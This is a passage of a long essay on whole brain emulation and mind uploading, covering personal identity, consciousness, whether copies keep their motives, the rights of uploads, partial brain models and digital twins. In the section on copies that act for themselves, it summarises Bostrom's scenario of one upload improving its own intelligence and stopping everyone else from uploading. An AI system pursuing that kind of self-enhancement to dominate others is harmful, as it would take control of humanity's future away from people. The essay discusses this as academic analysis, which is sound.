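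| 6a, social role | Fill a human role, at best so well that people who know the original can't tell the difference | Others can deal with it as they dealt with the person |
| 6b, mind | Have the same kind of conscious experience | A subject who can suffer or enjoy life |
| 6c, personal identity | Continue the original person's existence | The person survives |

The argument requires an emulation that meets at least criterion 5, which is loosely worded. The emulation only has to resemble the original brain more than any other brain and keep most of the person's memories and skills. Brains differ so much that a copy with serious faults might pass. The criterion also doesn't mention attachments or motives, which matter most to the argument.

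A generic emulation would have human drives that nobody designed, but it could not be an enhanced version of anyone because it would have no past. Criterion 6a adds less than it seems, because a mere simulation, such as the diary-trained model described earlier, might fool someone's friends.

Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine criteria 6a to 6c in detail. They thought an emulation could reach 6a without any strong metaphysical assumptions. Criterion 6b assumes multiple realizability, the philosophical idea that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. They added that even an exact material copy of a brain might fail 6c.

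### New powers and what the hardware allows

| Power | What it would offer | What current estimates support |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More thinking in each day | About five times human speed, but not ten |
| Copying | Working in several places at once | $300 million to $1.2 billion of chips for each copy running at the same time |
| Backup | Restarting after an accident | About 5 petabytes of storage for each saved state, and no extra processors |
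| Editing | Changing memory, ability or temperament | Hardware is not the obstacle |

Of an uploaded person's added powers, backup would be the easiest to supply with present technology. Early writers overestimated speed the most. In 1994, Hanson assumed that emulating a brain takes 10^15 instructions a second, and imagined uploads living about 260 times faster than people in bodies 7 millimetres tall. Simulating the neurons in the event-driven estimate described earlier takes about 300 times that rate.

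In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggests streamlining an upload's architecture, but people who had copied a brain without understanding it would not know what to streamline. They could still work by trial and error. Hanson describes making crude changes, such as the digital equivalent of drugs, then restarting from exactly the same state to try again. He does not recommend this, and if uploads are conscious, a person would experience every failed attempt.

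### A person copied twice

Suppose a laboratory scans a translator named Marta and starts two copies on the same day. One copy never alters its software. The other is edited every year, and each edit replaces 5% of whatever remains of Marta's original memories, habits and motives. Nobody can measure a mind this way, so the figures are only illustrative. The puzzle is that each edit preserves 95% of what was left of Marta the year before, yet less than half of the original remains after 14 years, and about a tenth after 45.

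In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete overhaul if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. By that standard, the edited copy is still Marta in year 45. Someone who cares about direct overlap with the original would say that most of Marta has gradually disappeared by then. Neither view identifies a year in which she stops existing.

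The unedited copy is a useful comparison because it changes too. It forgets things, makes friends and revises its opinions, as Marta would have done. If the edited copy differs no more from the original Marta than the unedited copy does, it has as good a claim to be her as most people have to be their younger selves.

The enhanced-human argument depends more on what the edits change and who chooses them. Edits might give Marta's copy knowledge of Japanese and a better memory without changing what it wants. But if an employer pays for the first edit, and it makes the copy enjoy unpaid overtime, then someone has designed one of the copy's goals while it is still 95% Marta. The claim that nobody designed the upload's goals can therefore become false in the first year, decades before anyone doubts that the copy is Marta.

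Competition could push uploads in this direction even if nobody forced them. In *Uploading*, Filiss quotes a 1993 passage in which Moravec imagines uploads buying mental programs from more efficient AIs, bit by bit, until nobody could consider them human. Schneider and Mandik describe a person who adds better circuits until, by the year 2250, only their origin separates them from an AI of standard design. The argument can still hold for a newly made upload, but these cases mean that its conclusion may stop being true later, and that an upload's origin is poor evidence of what it wants after many edits.

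### Is the upload the same person?

Chalmers gives one argument on each side. In the pessimistic one, a laboratory scans Dave without harming him and starts an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, the upload. It seems natural that BioDave, not DigiDave, should keep Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan could have made DigiDave into Dave.

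Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. A drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed cases in which surgeons divide a brain and put each half in a new body. Neither of the resulting people is identical to the original person, but on Parfit's view, the original person's relation to each of them contains what matters in survival.

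The optimistic argument starts with surgeons who replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It would be strange to say that the first replacement killed him. If none of the later ones does either, the fully electronic system after 100 months is still Dave. The surgeons could then do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds, and there seems to be no reason why replacing everything at once should be different. A pessimist can reply that Dave survives because of the stages in between, just as a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time, while a replica built from new planks is a different ship.

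Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload, though he would hesitate before a destructive one and has much more confidence in gradual replacement. But brain emulation requires scanning a dead brain, and nobody knows how to replace a living one neuron by neuron. The best argument for survival therefore applies to a procedure that is even further off than scanning.

Olson further argues that if two computers load the same scan, each upload has an equal claim to be the original, but one person cannot be two people. A common reply is that people survive only when they have a single successor. On that view, if you were scanned and walked out of the clinic feeling fine, you would still cease to exist as soon as someone ran the copy.

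In another of Olson's cases, British and Austrian philosophers have the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British want to question a replica, to spare the man himself, while the Austrians want the real Wittgenstein back, but both groups would have to do exactly the same thing.

Olson thinks these puzzles come from a deeper problem. In his view, people are material things, either organisms or brains, and a material thing cannot survive having all its matter replaced at once. A living body also replaces its atoms, but gradually. Nobody could send a dog by telegraph, and he sees no reason why a person should be different.

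One reply is that a person is a kind of pattern. Mandik compares a mind to a novel, which remains one story however many copies there are. Schneider objects that stories and programs are abstract, so they never change or cause anything, while minds do both. Olson makes much the same objection, and it is a good one against the claim that a person literally is a pattern.

Olson suggests that defenders of uploading might do better to say that people are made of stages spread out in time, so that a person's earlier stages could be in a brain and later ones in a computer. This view requires a strange theory of objects, in which a singer's nose and all of Yugoslavia also make up a single thing.

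Hayworth cites an operation for some brain aneurysms in which surgeons cool the patient until all communication between neurons stops, for up to an hour. Patients wake up as themselves, which is strong evidence that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity. It doesn't answer Olson, because these patients keep the same brain throughout.

Asking the upload would not settle the matter either. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Chalmers predicts that people will accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it. He may be right about what people would believe, but their uploaded friends would say the same things even if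 he were wrong that gradual uploading is survival.

Philosophers disagree about the third step of the argument, that the upload is the original person. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about teleportation that rebuilds a person from new matter, which raises much the same problem. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. The weaker conclusion doesn't depend on the third step, because even if DigiDave is someone new, he still has Dave's character and motives, which nobody designed.

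### Is the upload conscious?

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious. Each electronic part does exactly what the old neurons did, so the patient behaves as before and reports no change. Consciousness could vanish at one particular replacement, fade over many, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have ended it. If it faded, some patients would see only in black and white yet sincerely insist that their colour vision had not changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays. His view is a form of functionalism, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another rather than on what they are made of.

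Chalmers argues that a simulation can have properties that depend only on organization. For example, a simulated computer is a computer. He is replying to the familiar objection that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and his answer is that wetness also depends on the material.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a stricter version of this reply. They accept that matching behaviour is not enough, because a giant table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would also match it. They also reject cases in which an observer merely labels a machine's states so that they seem to follow the right steps. They require the machine's own physical states to play the roles that the brain's states play, so that interfering with one part changes the others in the corresponding way. If consciousness depends on this kind of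 organization, a simulation that has it is conscious. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present computer has it.

An emulation is a much better candidate for consciousness than most software, since by definition it reproduces the brain's internal chain of cause and effect. But the chips running it may be wired quite differently from a brain, and integrated information theory ties consciousness to the cause-and-effect structure of the physical hardware. Kanai and Ma describe a 2024 paper in which Findlay and colleagues argue that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does and still, by this theory, lack its experience. An upload on ordinary chips would then fail criterion 6b however accurate it was, though the same upload might pass on a machine whose physical connections resembled a brain's. Someone who holds this theory can accept the fading of experience that Chalmers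 finds incredible.

Biological naturalists reject functionalism for a different reason. They hold that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that this view has been gaining ground. Anil Seth's 2025 version, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, connects consciousness with keeping a fragile body alive. An upload would remember having such a body, but would now be kept running by a power supply.

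*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a related view, that everything in a brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, is so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the whole computation. This view denies scale separation, on which emulation depends. If it is right, emulations that leave out the finer scales should behave wrongly, and experimenters could detect that. Seth's version does not predict this, because an unconscious upload could behave perfectly.

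The two camps may be able to compromise. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* suggests using biological naturalism as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness. An emulation might then need finer detail, but it would not be ruled out in advance.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on different materials. It would certainly persuade many people, but it should not persuade supporters of integrated information theory, who predict that an upload on ordinary chips would behave the same way but feel nothing. A 2025 expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, lists brain emulation and gradual replacement among the reasons to think digital minds are possible, and a possible need for a biological substrate among the reasons for doubt. Emulation is probably functionalists'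 strongest case for machine consciousness, but no available test would show whether they are right.

### Would the copy keep the person's motives?

Mandelbaum doubts that emulation would deliver the superintelligence and immortality he thinks its supporters want. He disputes the idea that a wiring diagram is enough. The diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry, which affects temperament, so the upload of a lively person might turn out sluggish.

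Supporters can reply that the copy should include the missing chemistry. Mandelbaum calls this position subneural functionalism and thinks it makes the timetable unrealistic, because the finer the relevant details, the more there is to measure. He is right about copies made from wiring alone, but he moves too quickly to copying a brain molecule by molecule. Stopping at chemical concentrations, the roadmap's level 6, would be very demanding but far easier than copying every molecule.

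His second argument is about motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads that feel nothing may also want nothing, and without desires they may not have beliefs either. They would then only perform calculations, and nobody would know how to direct them.

This is less convincing for a complete upload. Brain processes cause a person to get out of bed, and an emulation that reproduces them will get its robot body out of bed. An upload that did nothing would fail criterion 5, whether or not it was conscious. Mandelbaum could still deny that an unfeeling upload has desires in the full sense, but it would have states that guide its behaviour just as desires guided the original's. That is enough for the behavioural part of the enhanced-human argument. Copies that leave out some of these causes are a different matter, discussed in the next section.

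### Can someone be both enhanced and human?

Michael Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that an uploaded person could not be both human and radically enhanced. Human consciousness, in his view, depends on a body with hormones, pain, hunger and memory lapses, and on a life among friends, rivals and family. A machine that supplied all of these would produce just another humanlike person, though perhaps a more durable one. Radically new abilities would make the result something else, so the person who wanted them would not be there to enjoy them.

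He also objects that recording a brain at one moment is like recording a millisecond of a Beethoven symphony. That would be a fair criticism of a scan that captured only which neurons were firing. But a scan of synapses records the lasting changes left by years of experience, so it is more like a copy of the score.

The point about bodies is partly an engineering problem. Mandelbaum, a critic of uploading, thinks that anyone who could already copy a whole brain would have little trouble giving the upload senses, limbs and things to interact with. Bess's dilemma is harder to escape, but it applies to some of the four powers more than others. Having a backup doesn't change what an upload thinks or wants. Running five times faster doesn't change how its mind works, though it would make conversation with ordinary people tedious and might slowly cut the upload off from them. Bess's warning applies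 most directly to editing, and Chalmers's advice to go one small step at a time helps only if someone checks how much the upload has changed in total.

### Copies that act for themselves

An upload with a fully human psychology would still have its own interests. If Dave were uploaded, the original (BioDave) and the copy (DigiDave) would want the same house. Each would look after himself, and the more their experiences differed, the less either could speak for the other. The enhanced-human argument shows where an upload's goals come from, but not that the upload will serve anyone else's goals, including those of the person it copies.

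*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists a takeover by an upload among the ways humanity might lose most of its future. In this scenario, one upload improves its own intelligence, uses the improvement to find further ones, and gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else from uploading. The world then reflects the preferences of a single, possibly selfish person, so every goal in the scenario has a human origin.

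Large numbers of copies could cause trouble even if no upload were unusually selfish. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could expect to earn enough to make its life worth living. If even a few lawyers reason this way, copying continues until pay falls to the lowest amount that any of them will accept, and many of the remaining lawyers are copies of one person. This process also selects for certain values, because investors would lend to people who work hard for little pay and don't mind that a copy may have to shut down when its money runs out. Within a few rounds of copying, copies of a few very unusual people could make up most of the upload population.

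Nobody would have designed that population's goals, and each member might be a recognizable human being, but their typical values could be very far from those of most people alive today. Hanson responds that uploads should be brought fully into society. Short people could in principle band together and kill the tall, he writes, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. He thinks violence is more likely between groups that live apart, which is a reason not to ban uploads or confine them to separate places. This is sensible advice for the first few uploads, but it is harder to apply to a million copies of one lawyer, because the copies may well prefer to associate with each other.

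Nobody could afford to run that many copies at current chip prices, so this objection applies to a later stage of the technology. But it does show that the argument's last step draws too simple a contrast between an enhanced human and an independent artificial mind. An upload could be both human in character and a new, independent agent. A later section discusses whether uploads would still be safer than other kinds of AI.

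### What a complete upload would be owed

If all six steps hold and the upload is conscious, uploading doesn't change who the person is or what others owe them. They keep their property, marriage, debts and criminal record. Nobody may own them, delete them, or copy or edit them without their consent. They would also need some protections that other people don't. Hanson points out that thieves who stole one copy could force millions of duplicates to work as slaves, and that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence.

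Branching makes these claims harder to satisfy, because two copies of Marta cannot both have all of her savings. Hanson imagines that the original keeps the painting, the spouse and the job, while the copy starts from nothing. This could be fair if Marta agreed to it before the scan, since both successors would remember agreeing. If both were digital, neither would be the original, and they might have to draw lots. For crimes, Hanson suggests a workable rule, though perhaps not the best one. Every copy would be responsible for what any of them does, and they could insure one another against fines.

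If instead the upload is conscious but is not the original person, it is a new human being, in the psychological sense, with a full claim to life and decent treatment but no automatic claim to the original's estate. If the scan was destructive, the original has died and the heirs inherit. Deleting one of several copies would also be serious. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, some supporters of emulation believe that each branch becomes a distinct person at once, so ending it is a death. On that view, a recent backup does not justify the deletion, because restoring it does not bring back the person who lived after it was saved. Hanson, however, expects many uploads to regard the loss of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party. He also expects competition to favour uploads who think this way, so their agreement is weak evidence that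 nothing bad has happened.

If only the behavioural part of the argument holds, the upload talks and works as Marta did but feels nothing, so it has no suffering to prevent or enjoyment to protect. Other people still have claims, since Marta may have left instructions about who could question a machine that holds all her memories, and her family and clients may have made agreements with it. Hanson's case against treating uploads as property also still applies, because an unfeeling upload that acts like a resentful slave could rebel like one.

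In practice nobody would know which of these situations they were in. As Chalmers notes, no instrument detects consciousness, and the upload would insist that it was conscious either way. How much harm a mistake would do depends on the right in question. Banning the torture of uploads would do almost no harm if they feel nothing, and would prevent something terrible if they do feel, so accurate human behaviour should be enough to justify the ban. But giving every copy a vote would be a problem even if all the copies were fully conscious, because whoever could afford the most chips could win an election.

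## The range from exact copy to design from scratch

The enhanced-human argument applies only to a complete copy of one person. Most of what people could build from brain data would fall short of that, but it might still be useful and recognizably human. The case for thinking so runs roughly as follows:

1. Brain models differ by degree in how much detail they take from real brains.
2. They also differ by degree in how much their builders understand about what each part of the brain does.
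3. An upload is the extreme case, with the most detail and the least understanding.
4. No gap separates uploads from AI designed from scratch, because models are possible all the way between them.
5. Useful human-like systems may therefore be possible well short of an upload.

Sandberg and Bostrom supply most of the first three steps. *WBE and DRL* (2018), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, comes closest to stating the conclusion. Gwern calls the choice between emulating a whole brain and designing AI from scratch a false dichotomy, and considers full emulation in some ways the least efficient route to general AI.

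The argument is weakest in the move from step 4 to step 5, because a continuous range of designs can still contain long stretches where none of them work.

### Detail and understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of knowledge about the brain and plot one against the other. Detailed knowledge covers how a piece of cortex is organized and how it responds to signals, while functional understanding covers why it is organized that way.

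Some computational neuroscientists build simplified networks to explain what a brain system does. If they succeeded completely, they would understand the function of every system, though the models that explained intelligence might not be intelligent themselves. Others add more and more biological detail to their models, such as ion channels, cell shapes and measured wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom call brain emulation the "logical endpoint" of the effort to model neurons and brain systems accurately. Their diagram places emulation at nearly complete detail and little understanding of function.

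Most existing models lie between these extremes. Modellers simplify where the biology is uncertain or computing power is limited, and one model can be detailed in some places and coarse in others. Software emulators also mix levels of detail. They can take shortcuts with arithmetic, but may need to simulate the electronics closely to reproduce an analogue video effect.

All this supports the first two steps. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected partial results to be useful in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. This supports the word "useful" in the conclusion, but not "human-like".

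### Seven scales in place of one

Zanichelli and colleagues grade the inner workings of brain models on seven scales. Each runs from a "pure simulation" to a "minimal brain emulation", with two steps in between.

| Property | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | Complete, verified connectome |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
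| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Model of each neuron | Not specified | Divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulators | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Steps of microseconds or less |

This minimum is demanding. The fruit fly model described earlier has measured wiring, but it doesn't meet the requirements for plasticity, neuromodulators or neuron models. The human model that the same team used to estimate computing needs would also fail, because its synapses change only briefly. Any level 4 emulation would fail too, because point neurons have no compartments. Yet the consensus at the 2007 workshop was that levels 4 to 6 might be enough. The minimum is therefore a judgment about what matters, and experiments could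 show that it is too strict.

Separate scales grade how complex a model's behaviour is, how much of a personality it shows, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether its learning lasts for seconds or years. Zanichelli and colleagues also rated published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model.

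### What comes from the brain and what builders fill in

| System | Taken from a brain or person | Filled in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual emulation | One person's wiring, synapses and cell properties | Update rules, measured in other brains | Not built |
| Generic emulation | Human cell types, wiring and update rules | Anything personal | Not built |
| Compressed emulation | Recordings of a running emulation | The inside of a cheaper network | Not built |
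| Measured wiring with trained parameters | The connectome of a circuit | Properties of cells and synapses | Built for fly vision |
| Network trained on brain recordings | Activity from many people | Wiring, cells and learning rules | Small experiments; large project announced in 2026 |
| Personal model of brain regions | One person's MRI signals | Everything inside each region | Built for thousands of people |
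| Language model imitating one person | The person's answers or writings | Everything else | Built |

A generic emulation could come from a single scan good enough to recover human drives and learning but not memories. It could also combine several brains, as the first worm connectome did. Averaging their synapse strengths is risky, because two people may know the same thing through quite different synapses, and the averaged brain might not know it at all. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (2023), Gwern points out that artificial networks with no parameters in common can be almost the same once someone matches up their parts correctly. If brains are like this too, researchers could align them before averaging. Testing this on whole mammal brains will require at least two connectomes.

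### Compressing an emulation

AI developers often train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which they call distillation. They could do the same with an emulation by running it through many situations, recording what it does, and training a smaller network to match.

If a compressed emulation needed only the computing power that Carlsmith estimates is enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, it would need between 300 and 14,000 times less than a moderately detailed emulation, depending on whether the detailed one used event-driven updates. Nobody knows whether compression could reduce computing power that much without losing what makes the emulation worth having.

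Whether the trained network counts as an emulation depends largely on what the trainers record. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could record the spikes entering and leaving each one, which would provide an enormous amount of training data. A network trained on this data would keep the brain's large-scale chain of cause and effect, so it could reasonably count as a coarser emulation. If the trainers record only what the emulated person says and does, they get far less information per hour, and the result is a simulation with the same weakness as a model trained on a diary.

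Matching the next few seconds of someone's responses is probably much easier than matching how their beliefs would change over ten years. Learning to match those changes might require running the full emulation for ten years of its own time, which would take two years even at five times human speed. If the emulation is conscious, a person would have to live through every hour of that training data. Compression requires a working emulation, so it could reduce the computing power needed for later copies but wouldn't help build the first one.

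### Learning from brain recordings

Gwern's 2018 proposal would use brain data to help train an ordinary neural network. A network that learns to recognize images usually gets one label per picture, such as "cat". A recording of someone's brain as they look at the picture contains much more information. Gwern suggests showing the same images to many people, adjusting a shared network slightly to better match one person's brain activity, and repeating this with the next person's recordings. The aim is for the network to learn the general method that every brain uses in its own way, rather than to copy any one person's brain.

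Simpler versions already existed. One approach trains a network to predict where people look while driving, so that it does not have to learn from scratch which parts of a scene matter. Other researchers used readers' eye movements to help a program shorten sentences, and recordings of scalp voltages (EEG) to improve a model of music. Gwern was surprised that EEG helped at all, but suspected that adding much more ordinary data would usually work better. That was a good guess, since the strongest AI systems since then have relied on huge amounts of ordinary data, not on brain recordings.

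*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* extends the idea to individuals. Brain data is patchy, with single-neuron recordings from one mouse, EEG from another and wiring from a third. Gwern therefore proposes dividing a model brain into modules, one per region. Each module would learn from whatever data exists for its region, and together they would have to reproduce whole-brain measurements such as EEG, or even the results of personality tests. As scans improved, engineers could replace one learned module at a time with a realistic model of the same region. To upload a person, they would start with the general model and scan only the regions that make that person different.

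This would turn the continuum argument into an engineering plan, in which a rough imitation gradually becomes an emulation. But the plan is only a sketch, and Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the modules on whole-brain data.

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a much larger attempt to learn from brain recordings. The project will train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for it, and the data collection should take five years. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), a powerful MRI scanner shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors show when it occurs to within about a millisecond.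 In the first of ten planned rounds, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced.

The team's boldest hypothesis is that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will predict brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute suggests that these predictions could rival recordings from inside the skull.

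This could work for activity that is similar in everyone. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains around 16,000 neurons, and a vast number of spike patterns would give the same scanner reading. The model would have to select one using regularities learned from other data. It might predict a typical response very well and still contain no information about which synapses store a participant's memory of their first school. Zanichelli and colleagues gave such methods little space in their report because scans from outside the skull don't provide the detail an emulation needs. Recordings from electrodes in surgical patients' brains would be a fair test of the Stanford hypothesis.

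### Digital twins

People use "digital twin" for several different things. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* defines a digital twin brain as a model of one specific person's brain that is kept up to date with new measurements. By that definition, a model trained on 100 people is not a twin of anyone, though it could become one if researchers tuned it to a single person and kept measuring them. People also use the term for the model of mouse visual cortex described earlier, which Bai (2025) compares to a flight simulator in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*.

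Very coarse personal models already exist. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes brain models of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each model has 90 connected regions containing groups of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The researchers adjusted every model until its simulated MRI signals resembled a scan of the person at rest.

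In a comparison of 2,018 participants, the personal models matched brain activity 12% better on average than models fitted to a group, and only 19 people's models showed no improvement. The settings for excitability also tended to correlate with the amount of grey matter in each region (0.266 on average), although the researchers had not used grey matter to fit them. So the models seem to capture something real about each person, but they contain no memories and don't produce behaviour.

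Other digital twins don't use brain data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested language models that imitate particular people. Each model received one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The real people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes.

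| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with the person's full answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Even random answers score well on this measure, so the correlation better shows whether a twin captures how its person differs from other people. That correlation is about 0.2, roughly as strong as the link between height and intelligence. Twins given more than 500 of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts.

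Peng and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used two-hour interviews to predict people's answers, and did so 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers. Peng's team could not tell how much the interviews had overlapped with the test questions. Newer language models may do better than those in either study. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a twin by how much its prose sounds like someone.

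### Why these systems do not form a line

Only a few pairs of these systems can be ranked by how close they are to an upload. One model is clearly closer than another if it is at least as close on every scale and closer on some, but most pairs don't meet that condition. The largest human-scale simulations include as many neurons as a human brain but have invented wiring, while the fly model has measured wiring and about 127,000 neurons. A language model imitating someone may score well on behaviour but takes nothing from that person's brain. The 90-region models represent a particular person's brain, but in very little detail.

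The order becomes even less clear when models are also graded on how easily new measurements can correct them, as they are on the Warwick review's scale. An upload would be based on extremely detailed measurements but would do worst on updating, because the scan leaves no living brain to compare the copy with. A twin based on MRI is far coarser, but researchers can check it against the living person every month.

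How closely a model resembles people in general can differ from how closely it resembles one person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) compares language-model twins with real people in classic psychology experiments. One experiment involved framing, in which people respond differently to the same choice depending on how it is described. The twins closely matched the average human effect but gave almost no information about which people would depart from it. In another experiment, which tested whether people care more about the proportion of lives saved than the number, the twins gave their best information about individuals, but their average effect went in the wrong direction.

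These language models show that individuality does not always come last, after a system is already convincing as a generic human, although the order of the 2008 success criteria might suggest that it does. A brain emulation might behave differently.

A weaker form of the continuum argument holds despite this objection. If brain models vary in many ways, there are more kinds of partial copy to try, and some may be useful. But the argument no longer supports the idea that every step towards an upload produces something more human.

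### Does individuality need a threshold of detail?

Fiala thought capturing an individual would require at least level 4 of the 2008 ladder, and other workshop participants thought it would require at least level 5. If either view is right, models below the minimum level may be human-like but cannot be copies of anyone.

Traits probably require less detail than memories, which would explain how the 90-region models can capture differences between people despite being far less detailed. A general tendency, such as how easily a brain region becomes active, can show up in an average over millions of cells, but a memory of one afternoon probably depends on particular synapses, and averaging would erase it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that people who know an animal should be able to recognize it from an individual emulation of its brain. A coarse model might reproduce a dog's restlessness well enough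 for them to recognize it, but would not include the dog's memory of where it had buried a bone.

Gwern is more optimistic that an upload would need little scanning. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* estimates that people differ from one another by a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history", because human brains grow from almost identical genomes and learn about the same world. It also argues that identity survives large changes in most of the brain but is very sensitive to damage in certain areas, such as the prefrontal cortex.

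This is plausible for temperament and general knowledge, but harder to believe for memories and skills. A few megabytes would hold the text of several long books, which might cover the main facts of a life but hardly every face, tune and movement that a person has learned. Even if the personal part were that small, it could be spread across the brain, and technicians would then have to scan most of the brain to find it. The model would fill in any unscanned parts based on other people's brains, so some of the memories would be invented, though the person's friends might never notice.

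### Copies that are almost good enough

Hanson expected most "proto-uploads" (brain models that are not quite good enough) to go mad or attempt suicide because of errors in important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion. Less severe errors might leave a copy permanently confused, as if it were drunk. If this is right, a more accurate emulation isn't always a better one. An emulation that was 99% right could be worse, for itself and for anyone relying on it, than a crude model with no emotions.

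Judging by real brains, the kind of error in an emulation probably matters as much as its size. Some people lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and can still think and speak. But a few drinks can badly impair someone who has lost no brain tissue, because alcohol affects cells throughout the brain.

Scanning mistakes, such as a lost axon or a missed synapse, resemble scattered damage, so better scans may gradually improve the emulation. A wrong update rule for one type of cell affects every cell of that type, much as a drug would. An emulation could therefore have excellent wiring and still be mentally ill, and improving the wiring further would not help.

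Supporters of looser copying can reply that a generic system doesn't have to reproduce a particular person, so it has no one's memories to get wrong. Engineers can adjust its settings until it works, and training can do much of the adjusting, as when researchers used it to find the missing values in the fly vision model. With an upload, though, adjusting the settings until it behaves well could turn it into someone else.

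That reply is good if the goal is a useful system, but weaker if the system also has to be human-like, because Hanson expected the trouble to start with emotion and motivation. Builders could leave these out and get a more stable but less human mind. If they kept these in, a generic mind could be just as depressed or psychotic as a copy of a particular person.

The looser approaches have one advantage over full emulation because they don't depend on scale separation. If brains lack it, full emulation is impossible, but useful, less exact systems might still be possible.

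### Where moral standing begins

If there is no sharp line between a crude brain model and a complete one, there may be no obvious moment when a program becomes something that people can wrong. Sandberg discussed this in another 2014 paper, *Ethics of brain emulations*, and proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. He reasoned that it is better to be kind to a program that feels nothing than to be cruel to one that feels. Under this rule, an emulated mouse would have the same protection as a laboratory mouse.

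The rule is fairly easy to apply to animals, and some protections would be easier to provide in software than in a laboratory. Sandberg suggests that experimenters could block activity in an emulation's pain system, which would work like a painkiller without side effects. They could also save an emulated animal's state instead of killing it.

Partial copies are harder to assess. The 2008 success criteria include a stage at which a model shows basic activity typical of its species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness, but not the full range of behaviour. A human brain model at this stage might be awake in some sense yet unable to speak or move, so nobody could find out how it felt by asking. Doctors face a similar problem with unresponsive patients, and sometimes look for signs of awareness in their brain activity. Developers could do the same with an emulation, with the advantage that they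 could record every simulated neuron.

Development would probably have to pass through such stages many times, because developers find faults by running a program, changing it and running it again. If Hanson is right, many of those runs could contain someone in distress. The high price of chips limits how many flawed copies a laboratory can run at once, but not how many it can run one after another. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has compared creating the first conscious machines to deliberately producing infants with mental disabilities for research. The comparison is harsh, but it fits a laboratory that expects its first human emulations to be defective.

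Some precautions would take little effort. Developers could perfect their methods on small animals, keep early runs of human emulations short, and stop a run when its activity resembles that of a person in pain. A volunteer could agree before the scan on when the laboratory should give up. This last safeguard is not available for a generic emulation built from many brains. Engineers would have the advantage of not having to reproduce anyone, but nobody could consent to the risks as people do for themselves, because none of the donors would be the one who might suffer.

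Different rights could also begin at different points in the range, so the law would not need a single threshold for all of them. Only an individual copy could claim someone's savings, but protection from torture requires just the ability to suffer, which a generic human emulation, an emulated mouse or an emulated part of a person's brain might have.

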